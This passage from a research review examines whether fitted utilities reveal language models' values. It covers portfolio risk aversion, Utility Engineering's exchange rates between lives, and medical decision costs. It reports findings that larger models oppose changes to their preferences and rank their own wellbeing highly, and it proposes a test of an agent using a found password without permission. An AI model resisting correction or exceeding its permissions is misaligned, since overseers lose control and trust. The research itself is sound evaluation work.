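| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.260 | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.608 | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

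The scale rises in all four models, from 4% in Gemma 2 to almost fivefold in Llama 3.1 8B. Risk aversion falls by more than 40% in two models and rises by about a quarter in the other two. Ministral has the highest β when the models answer directly, and Gemma 2 has the highest when they reason first.

Position bias still grows when measured in points of return, so the larger scale does not account for the growth. The average label effect rises from 4.5 to 14.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.9 to 6.4 for Ministral, from 2.9 to 8.2 for Gemma 2 and from 1.0 to 1.9 for Qwen 3 8B.

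The estimates with reasoning are harder to interpret because the label logits depend on the text the model has just written. Suppose 70% of a model's explanations recommend portfolio A, each followed by a gap of 8 logits in favor of A, and the other 30% recommend B, each followed by a gap of 8 logits in favor of B. The average gap is 3.2 logits in favor of A, which would imply that the model picks A 96% of the time, but it actually picks A about 70% of the time.

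So part of the rise in κ may occur only because a model usually follows the recommendation it has just written. Even a researcher who can read the logits has to draw many explanations for every menu and count the final answers to measure how often the model chooses each portfolio. Buchanan and Foster don't say how many explanations they drew per menu.

Other studies also find that asking for reasons changes choices, but they don't agree on a simple direction. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models three pairs of gambles and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical justification. Explanations affected every model's choices, but affected conversational models more than those trained for mathematical reasoning. Choices were typically closest to maximizing the expected payoff when the model gave a one-sentence explanation rather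 than a mathematical justification.

The older OpenAI models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were also closer to risk neutral when they explained their choices, but Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B moved further from risk neutral in the portfolio task. There is therefore no standard adjustment from a β based on direct answers to one for a model with reasoning turned on, which needs a separate estimate.

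### Training a model to a known risk aversion

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true β, so a researcher can't tell whether an estimate of it is right. Buchanan and Foster therefore fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the weights with further training, toward β values they chose. The target was 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, for one version and 0.0045 for the other.

For each training menu, they calculated the logit gap that the target β* implies and penalized the model for missing it:

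loss = average of [gap − κ(Δμ − β*ΔR)]².

On the 6%/12% menu, a β* of 0.0001 and a κ of 1 imply that the model should favor the riskier portfolio by 5.85 logits. A model that favors the safer one by 0.3 logits therefore misses by 6.15 logits. In the version they ran, the penalty grows with the square of the miss up to 1 logit and linearly beyond that, so a few large misses cannot dominate the training.

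A model could come close to these targets in unwanted ways, such as by favoring the first label or putting much of its probability on tokens other than the labels. The full loss therefore adds terms with smaller weights. One rewards the model for putting its probability on the labels. Others require a gap of zero between identical portfolios and opposite gaps on a menu and its mirror. When a menu includes a dominated third portfolio, one term compares the gap between the original two portfolios with the target, and another compares it with the model's gap on the two-option menu. Further terms discourage preference cycles, require indifference somewhere along a path, and make the gap respond to small changes in return and risk at the rates the formula implies.

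The table compares the two trained models with the original one. Buchanan and Foster tested them on menus they had kept out of training.

| Measure | Original model | Target β of 0.0001 | Target β of 0.0045 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Estimated β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Standard error of β | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.000017 |
| Estimated κ | 0.039 | 1.001 | 0.719 |
| R² | 0.886 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
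| Completeness | 0.902 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Monotonicity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Continuity | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| IIA | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but neither does when the intervals are calculated from its standard errors. Those intervals run from about 0.000081 to 0.000093 and from about 0.004527 to 0.004593. The first target is more than four standard errors from its estimate, and the second is about three and a half. Rounding error is too small to explain either gap.

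The misses have little practical effect. On a menu where the portfolios differ by 3,000 units of R, close to the largest difference the grid allows, the first error changes the utility difference by 0.04 points and the second by 0.18. It is also unclear whether the estimator made these errors, because the estimates are compared with the β that the training aimed for. The model may have learned a slightly different β, which the regression then measured correctly.

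The axiom scores also need careful interpretation, because the extra terms train the model on nearly the same properties that the tests measure. High scores show that the training worked, but not all the scores improved. In the version with a target of 0.0045, five of 120 chains ended in a cycle, and IIA fell from 0.920 to 0.800. Most of the fall in IIA reflects the larger scale. When converted to points of return as before, the shift from adding a dominated portfolio shrank from at least 4.2 points to about 0.6.

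In an earlier training run with a simpler loss and a target β of 0.0001, the model scored only 0.606 on reflexivity and 0.355 on IIA. The estimated β still matched the target to four decimals, with an R² above 0.999. This supports the earlier point that position bias and IIA failures need not distort a β estimated from mirrored two-option menus.

The test menus were new but fairly similar to the training menus. Training used returns from 2% to 26% and standard deviations from 10% to 80%, which covers the whole test grid, so the trained model never had to apply its utility function to larger or smaller numbers than it had learned from. Buchanan and Foster also don't report tests of the trained models with other wordings or other kinds of decision.

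Such tests would be easy to add. Testing with the compact prompt would show whether a trained β stays stable under a change that shifted the original model's β by a factor of 60. A researcher could also go beyond portfolios by using the 13-question Grable and Lytton scale of risk tolerance, as *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) does with language models. Each answer scores from 1 for the most cautious to 4 for the most risk seeking, so a model trained toward a higher β should have a lower total.

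### What a recovered value establishes

*Lowered inter-stimulus discriminability hurts incremental contributions to learning*, a paper from outside AI research, distinguishes parameter recovery from model recovery. Parameter recovery means generating data with known parameters and checking that the estimator returns about the same values. Model recovery means generating data with one of several candidate formulas and checking that the same formula fits best.

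The fine-tuning experiment tests parameter recovery. It shows that if a model's logits follow V = μ − βR, the regression finds a β very close to the right one. It doesn't show that the logits of models without this fine-tuning follow that formula, and the regression would return a β even if they didn't.

The trained models provide a benchmark for fit. The quadratic formula leaves less than 1% of the variation in the gaps unexplained for models that have learned it, compared with 2% to 11% for the untrained models on the same kind of menu. The formula is therefore a good approximation for the untrained models, but something else also affects their choices. Running the trained models on random menus would make the benchmark more informative. If their κ stayed the same and their R² stayed near 1, the changes in the untrained models could not be a side effect of how the menus were drawn.

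For model recovery, the researcher would need at least two formulas. She could train one model toward V = μ − βR and another toward V = μ − 0.25σ, fit both formulas to each model's choices, and check whether the formula used in training fits better each time. If the quadratic formula fitted both models equally well, its good fit to a model without this training would be little evidence that the model penalizes R rather than the standard deviation.

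The target has to be comparable with the estimate. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) fits weights on five attributes to a model's choice probabilities, then rescales them so that the largest has an absolute value of 100, the same scale as the target weights. This makes it easy to check how the model trades one attribute against another, but it discards the overall scale, so a model with the right trade-offs would match the target even if its choices were nearly random. Reporting κ separately, as in the portfolio study, avoids this problem.

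The method for closed models has not had a comparable test, since the fine-tuning experiment used logits. A simple test requires no language model. The researcher picks values for β, κ and the label effect, calculates the choice probabilities for her menus, draws 20 simulated answers to each, and estimates the parameters from the counts. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often the confidence interval contains the true β. She can then let the label effect vary between menus, or make the gaps flatten, to see how far off the estimate becomes.

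### Checks for judging an estimate

Someone who has to decide how much to trust a published β, or any similar price, can go through these checks:

1. Look for estimates from at least three wordings, and call two models different only if their ranges do not overlap. In the portfolio study, Qwen 3 8B (0.0031 to 0.0036) and Gemma 4 (0.0044 to 0.0050) pass this test.
2. Look for a second set of menus drawn at random, with κ estimated separately for close choices and lopsided ones.
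3. Find out how many menus remained after the researcher removed invalid answers.
4. Compare κ with its standard error. If it is only a few standard errors from zero, ask for a Fieller interval.
5. Compare each axiom score with what random choice would score, and convert shifts in logits to the units of the utility function.
6. Ask whether the method recovers known parameters from simulated data with the same menus and number of answers, and whether the fit would reveal a wrong formula.
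7. Make sure that the model answered as it will in use, either directly or after reasoning, and with outcomes of a similar size.

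## Whether the estimates describe a model's values

An estimate that passed all these checks would predict which portfolio a model picks from a new menu, but it would not show that the model would act on the same preference anywhere else. Many researchers are concerned about such action because a model that ranks some outcomes above others might work toward them without being asked.

### The evidence for coherent values

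Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the strongest case that fitted utilities describe values. They compiled 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed these in pairs to 23 models and asked each model which implied state of the world it would prefer. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, each model answered 20 times per pair, ten times in each order. Their default rule requires about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

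These outcomes have no shared attributes, such as return and risk, from which to calculate V. Each outcome therefore gets its own normally distributed utility, with mean m and variance s²:

P(x over y) = Φ([m(x) − m(y)] / √[s²(x) + s²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the model picks the first outcome 84% of the time. If one variance rises to 1.26, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the probability to 69%. This is Thurstone's model with noise that can differ between outcomes.

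A formula with about a thousand parameters can fit a lot of noise, so it should be tested on pairs left out of the fit. The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferred outcome in 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The largest models had cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random preferences. Accuracy on the left-out pairs also rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (correlation 0.76).

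Beyond consistency, Mazeika and colleagues found that in larger models, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Larger models also valued intermediate events more in line with the outcomes those events were likely to lead to, but this pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Linear formulas could predict a large model's utilities from its internal activations, but this did not work for a small model.

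Mazeika and colleagues used the same kind of data to draw conclusions about what models value. They report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their preferences changed, but also more opposed to gaining power by coercion. They conclude that language models have "genuine internal utilities" and that value systems have already emerged in them.

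The evidence for a consistent ranking is good, but the ranking could come from something other than the model's values. A model that sorted descriptions by how welcome they sound would also produce few cycles. The results on lotteries and intermediate events are harder to explain this way, because the model has to take probabilities and consequences into account. But the experiments only record answers about hypothetical events. Even in the museum example, the model only names the painting it would save. The paper's first author has replied to this objection that what a language model says is effectively what it does. That is true of a model that gives advice, but less true of one that has to carry out a long task.

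### How an exchange rate can become large

The claim about American and Japanese lives depends on a second calculation. For each nationality, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N people as

U(N) = a ln N + b,

and then looked for the numbers of people at which two nationalities have the same utility. If a is the same for both, the exchange rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. A model that reacts weakly to the number of people has a small a, which makes the exchange rate large, just as a weight on price near zero inflated the hotel valuations.

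Suppose Δb is 0.5 and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of people, the model picks the favored nationality 69% of the time, whatever the value of a. The exchange rate is 2.7 to 1 if a is 0.5, and 12 to 1 if a is 0.2. But with an a of 0.2, the model would save ten people rather than one person of the same nationality only 68% of the time, so its large exchange rate reflects a weak response to numbers as much as a strong preference between nationalities.

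The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The original prompt asked the model to compare two observations about the world, without saying that choosing one group meant the other would die. A critic reran the experiment using the released code and added the fate of the other group to each option. GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives for one Japanese life, and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives for one atheist life. The ranking of Nigerian, Japanese and American lives stayed the same.

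The first author replied that the prompt was meant to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implies, so spelling out the deaths changes what the model is comparing. This is a fair defense of the measurement, but it weakens the published interpretation. If the utility of "100 people are saved" includes everything the news implies about a country, it isn't the value of a life there.

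The claim about selfishness has a similar problem. GPT-4o mini gave much less weight to the wellbeing of "you" when "you" was described as an AI assistant, and even less to the wellbeing of an AI assistant not referred to as "you". The model may therefore not have interpreted "you" as an AI.

The exact figures have nonetheless circulated widely. A post introducing a later study with a similar method, Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, repeats that GPT-4o values a Nigerian life at about 20 American ones. By the critic's figures, the ratio is about 12 with the original wording and 2 with the new one. A comment on *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates* quotes *Utility Engineering*'s first author as saying that reasoning before answering brings the rates much closer to 1. The commenter concludes that the effect disappears, which is a stronger claim than the quotation supports. The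 ranking still appears more stable than the exchange rates that made the result alarming.

### Whether preferred outcomes improve a model's work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for things they want, as people usually do. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: lives saved, grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species, and political policies. In all 28 combinations of model and domain, the fitted utilities predicted at least 88.9% of held-out choices, with an average of 94.4%.

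They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. In each of 8,400 comparisons, a model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes. The table shows how often the first condition in each row won, excluding ties.

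| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make an effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome did not reliably improve any model's work on any task, while the effort instruction did so in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing the essays changed this. Quality was no better with a preferred outcome than with the baseline prompt, and the effort instruction easily beat that baseline, so the models still had room to improve.

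The count of zero out of 28 is weaker evidence than it seems. Each combination has at most 300 comparisons, and after correction for 28 tests, a win rate must reach about 59% to count as reliable, so a true rate of 55% would usually be missed. The pooled result is more informative. The top of its interval, 53.6%, corresponds to log odds of 0.14, compared with 1.20 for the effort instruction, so any average effect of the preferred outcome is probably at most about an eighth as large as the instruction's effect.

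This is good evidence that the fitted utilities do not work as incentives for writing quality in these models, but it does not show that the models have no preferences. A conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Developers train models to do good work for any user, so a model with real preferences could still write equally well regardless of them. A model may also not believe that a sponsor will save a thousand people because of its essay, although it reacted to harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt.

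The models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, which complicates the null result because it means the stated consequences can affect quality, at least when they are bad enough. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid those outcomes, so the drop in quality may be a trained form of refusal. The pairs with the largest utility gaps also showed a significant effect, but only in the policy domain, and it seemed to come from worse work for disliked policies rather than better work for liked ones.

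The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Before choosing the writing tasks, the researchers tried a strong exhortation on three standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. Even this direct instruction did not raise the scores, so a null result on those tests would not have been evidence about preferences.

Preferences may also show up in behavior other than the quality of a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models kept working on an agentic task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. Persistence may respond to preferences more easily than quality does, because a model can just stop working.

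Zhou and Ackerman are right that a worrying preference in a menu is not necessarily a safety problem, but it can be one when the model's job is to choose. A model that picks portfolios or shortlists job candidates makes the same kind of choice that the menus measure, so a biased ranking causes harm whether or not the underlying preference would motivate the model to write a better essay.

### Costs inferred from medical decisions

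In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied decisions closer to those a model might really make. They gave models information about a patient and asked for one of three decisions: the patient has the disease, the patient does not have it, or the model defers. In a separate session, they asked for the probability of the disease. They used four diagnostic problems and tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning.

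Interpreting the model's decision requires its probability of disease, p, because the same decision can reflect different losses. Let F be the loss from missing a disease divided by the loss from a false alarm. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, diagnosing the disease has an expected loss of 1 − p and ruling it out has an expected loss of Fp. A model that diagnoses the disease at a probability of 30% must have an F above 2.3, while one that does so at 60% needs only an F above 0.67. If F is 4 and deferring has a fixed loss of 0.5, the model should rule out the disease below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between.

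Yamin and colleagues put these expected costs into the logit rule and estimated the ratios from the decisions. They also asked the models what costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the relevant probabilities, implied the decision the model made.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability in prompt | Fitted costs, true probability in prompt |
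|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

In their reports, all the models tended to exaggerate how much more weight they gave a missed disease than a false alarm. Describing a specific patient before asking how they weighed the two errors did not reliably improve these reports. A user who asks a model how it weighs errors therefore can't count on an accurate answer.

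The comparison favors the fitted costs somewhat, because Yamin and colleagues fitted and scored them on the same decisions. The fitted costs can also score well when a model isn't making a real trade-off. Some models deferred almost every time under the basic prompt, and a deferral cost near zero reproduces that behavior.

When the prompt stated the probability, the models deferred less, so the fitted cost of deferring rose. This happened even when the number was the model's own earlier estimate, which added no medical evidence. The fitted costs therefore depend on how the case is presented as well as on the model, and anyone who changes the presentation has to estimate them again.

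Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the target or overshot it. For GPT-5, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. This happened most often with DeepSeek.

The fitted costs still had some predictive value. For each instruction, Yamin and colleagues calculated how much a model's losses would fall if it adopted the stated costs exactly. The correlation between this predicted reduction and the actual one was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they used the costs fitted after the instruction, but that calculation uses the decisions it is supposed to explain. For prompts that supplied the true probability, the prediction failed, with a correlation of −0.26 when they assumed that the costs stayed the same. A utility function estimated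 under one prompt can therefore help predict the effect of changing the goal but mislead about the effect of adding information.

### Four readings of a fitted parameter

These results leave several ways to interpret a number like β. The table gives an observation that would count against each of them.

| Reading of β | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A preference of the model's own | β simply follows whichever investor the prompt describes |
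| A default for vague instructions | β hardly moves when the instructions state a different risk attitude |
| A report of typical human preferences | People who choose from the same menus have a clearly different β |
| A product of the prompt | β stays about the same across wordings, menus and tasks |

The portfolio study makes the first reading difficult to test. Its prompt is about "your annual financial portfolio", but a language model has no portfolio and no retirement or rent to fund. To answer, it has to treat the question as being about some unspecified person, so a positive β could describe the risk aversion of an imagined investor rather than the model's own.

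Buchanan and Foster favor the second reading. They describe β as the default preference that a model reveals when its instructions leave the trade-off open. That description is reasonable for a model such as Gemma 4, whose β hardly changed with the wording, but "default" suggests more stability than Llama 3.1 8B has. A default should also give way to clear instructions. In the medical study, instructions only partly replaced the models' usual costs, so a user who states what she wants may still get some of the default.

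In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the third reading. They wrote 28 life stories and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They showed pairs of stories to Americans and to GPT-5.4 and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. In the human sample, 2,907 people made 29,748 choices, which the researchers weighted to resemble the adult population. They prompted GPT-5.4 to answer as a human and collected its answers before the survey results were public, so the model could not have copied them.

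GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This can happen when a model usually picks the option most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer one story, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular story agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. The sizes of the model's trade-offs were also fairly close to people's. For longevity and hardship at work, the two attributes they could measure most precisely, the model's valuations were within 50% of the human ones.

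GPT-5.4 has no income to give up for a longer life, but its choices implied a human-like price for one. A model can therefore have a well-defined rate of exchange because it represents what people want. The experiment does not show that a model does this without being asked to answer as a human. Other results suggest that it often doesn't, because most of the dictator game estimates and several from the hotel study were far from the human ones. Buchanan and Foster did not give their menus to people, so their estimates of β cannot be compared with human ones to test this explanation.

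Some evidence for the fourth reading comes from outside finance. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) had models choose between a premium product and a cheaper one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt gave a reason connected with pleasure as when it gave a practical one. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect, while paying with a gift card raised premium choices by only 36%.

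Some of these effects are consistent with a real preference. People also spend more on treats, and the reason for a purchase is relevant to the choice. A change in β when the same numbers appear in a table is stronger evidence against a real preference, because the table gives the model no new reason to prefer either portfolio.

Contradictions between a model's numerical answers are also hard to explain as a response to circumstances. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge what a person would pay for items. If someone would pay $60 for one item and $45 for another, she should need $15 to accept the second in place of the first. The models' judgments broke such rules enough that Ford and colleagues concluded no single utility function could summarize them faithfully. This is also a problem for the third reading, because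 the models were asked to report a person's preferences and gave inconsistent numbers.

The readings can overlap, because a model might have learned a default from human writing and one wording might bring out that default more strongly than another. Where the default came from doesn't decide whether it is the model's own, since training produced everything the model does. A more useful experiment would vary the portfolio's owner. The researcher could estimate β for "your" portfolio, a retired teacher's, a hedge fund's and an account whose profits an AI system keeps, using several wordings for each. She could then add an explicit risk attitude to every prompt.

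If β changed with the owner and matched the stated attitude, it would be a default or a report about people. If part of β stayed the same for every owner and persisted despite the instructions, it would be more plausible that the model has a preference of its own. If β depended more on the wording than on the owner, the fourth reading would be the best one.

### From one-token answers to agents

Buchanan and Foster compare one-token choices to fast, intuitive thinking in people. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, usually reasons before it chooses and works from much more text than a two-sentence menu. In the portfolio study, reasoning raised β in some cases and lowered it in others. Reasoning also apparently brought the exchange rates between lives closer to equality. A one-token estimate is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate made under the conditions in which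 the agent will work.

Long contexts may be less of a problem than they seem. *Utility Engineering*'s first author says that a model's utilities stayed very stable when the researchers measured them at different points in the logs of long programming tasks. But they did this by asking the model to compare outcomes, and did not test whether those utilities affected the programming.

An agent also has to come up with its own options. In a menu, the researcher has already found the two portfolios and described them with comparable numbers. An agent whose β indicates strong caution could still take a large risk because it underestimated the danger or never thought of a safer plan. As in the medical study, its actions depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences, so the researcher would have to measure both.

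Other agents add a further complication because the best move then depends on what they do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fifteen choice tasks for checking whether the preferences they reveal are consistent with those inferred from strategic interactions. An estimate from portfolio menus would need a similar check before anyone used it to predict how a model negotiates.

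Drawing conclusions about safety from portfolio choices is a larger step still, because nothing in the portfolio formula represents deception, permission or shutdown. A model with a high β might take fewer risks with money and be no more willing to let its operators turn it off. Some outcomes in *Utility Engineering* do involve these subjects, but the answers are about described events and have all the interpretation problems already mentioned.

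The method could still be useful if the menus contained the trade-off a researcher wants to measure. Suppose one plan has a 70% chance of completing a task within the agent's permissions, and another has a 90% chance but uses a password without permission. By varying the probabilities, the researcher could estimate how many percentage points of success the model gives up to stay within its permissions. She could then put the same model in a secure test environment, leave a password where the model can find it, and check whether the estimate predicts how often the model uses it.

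A model might refuse the second plan in every menu, so that no finite penalty fits its choices, and still use the password halfway through a difficult task. The menus would then have measured how the model answers questions about permission. Predicting the agent's behavior on tasks that the researcher had not used to fit the estimate would be much better evidence of a value than another high consistency score.

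The published tests also cover few of the most capable models. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest ones because of the cost, so their null result comes from models such as GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. Mikaelson and colleagues studied newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but their estimates are about attitudes to gambles. In *Utility Engineering*, coherence increased with capability, so a link between utilities and behavior that is absent in smaller models could appear in larger ones. Researchers would have to repeat the behavioral tests on each new generation to find out.
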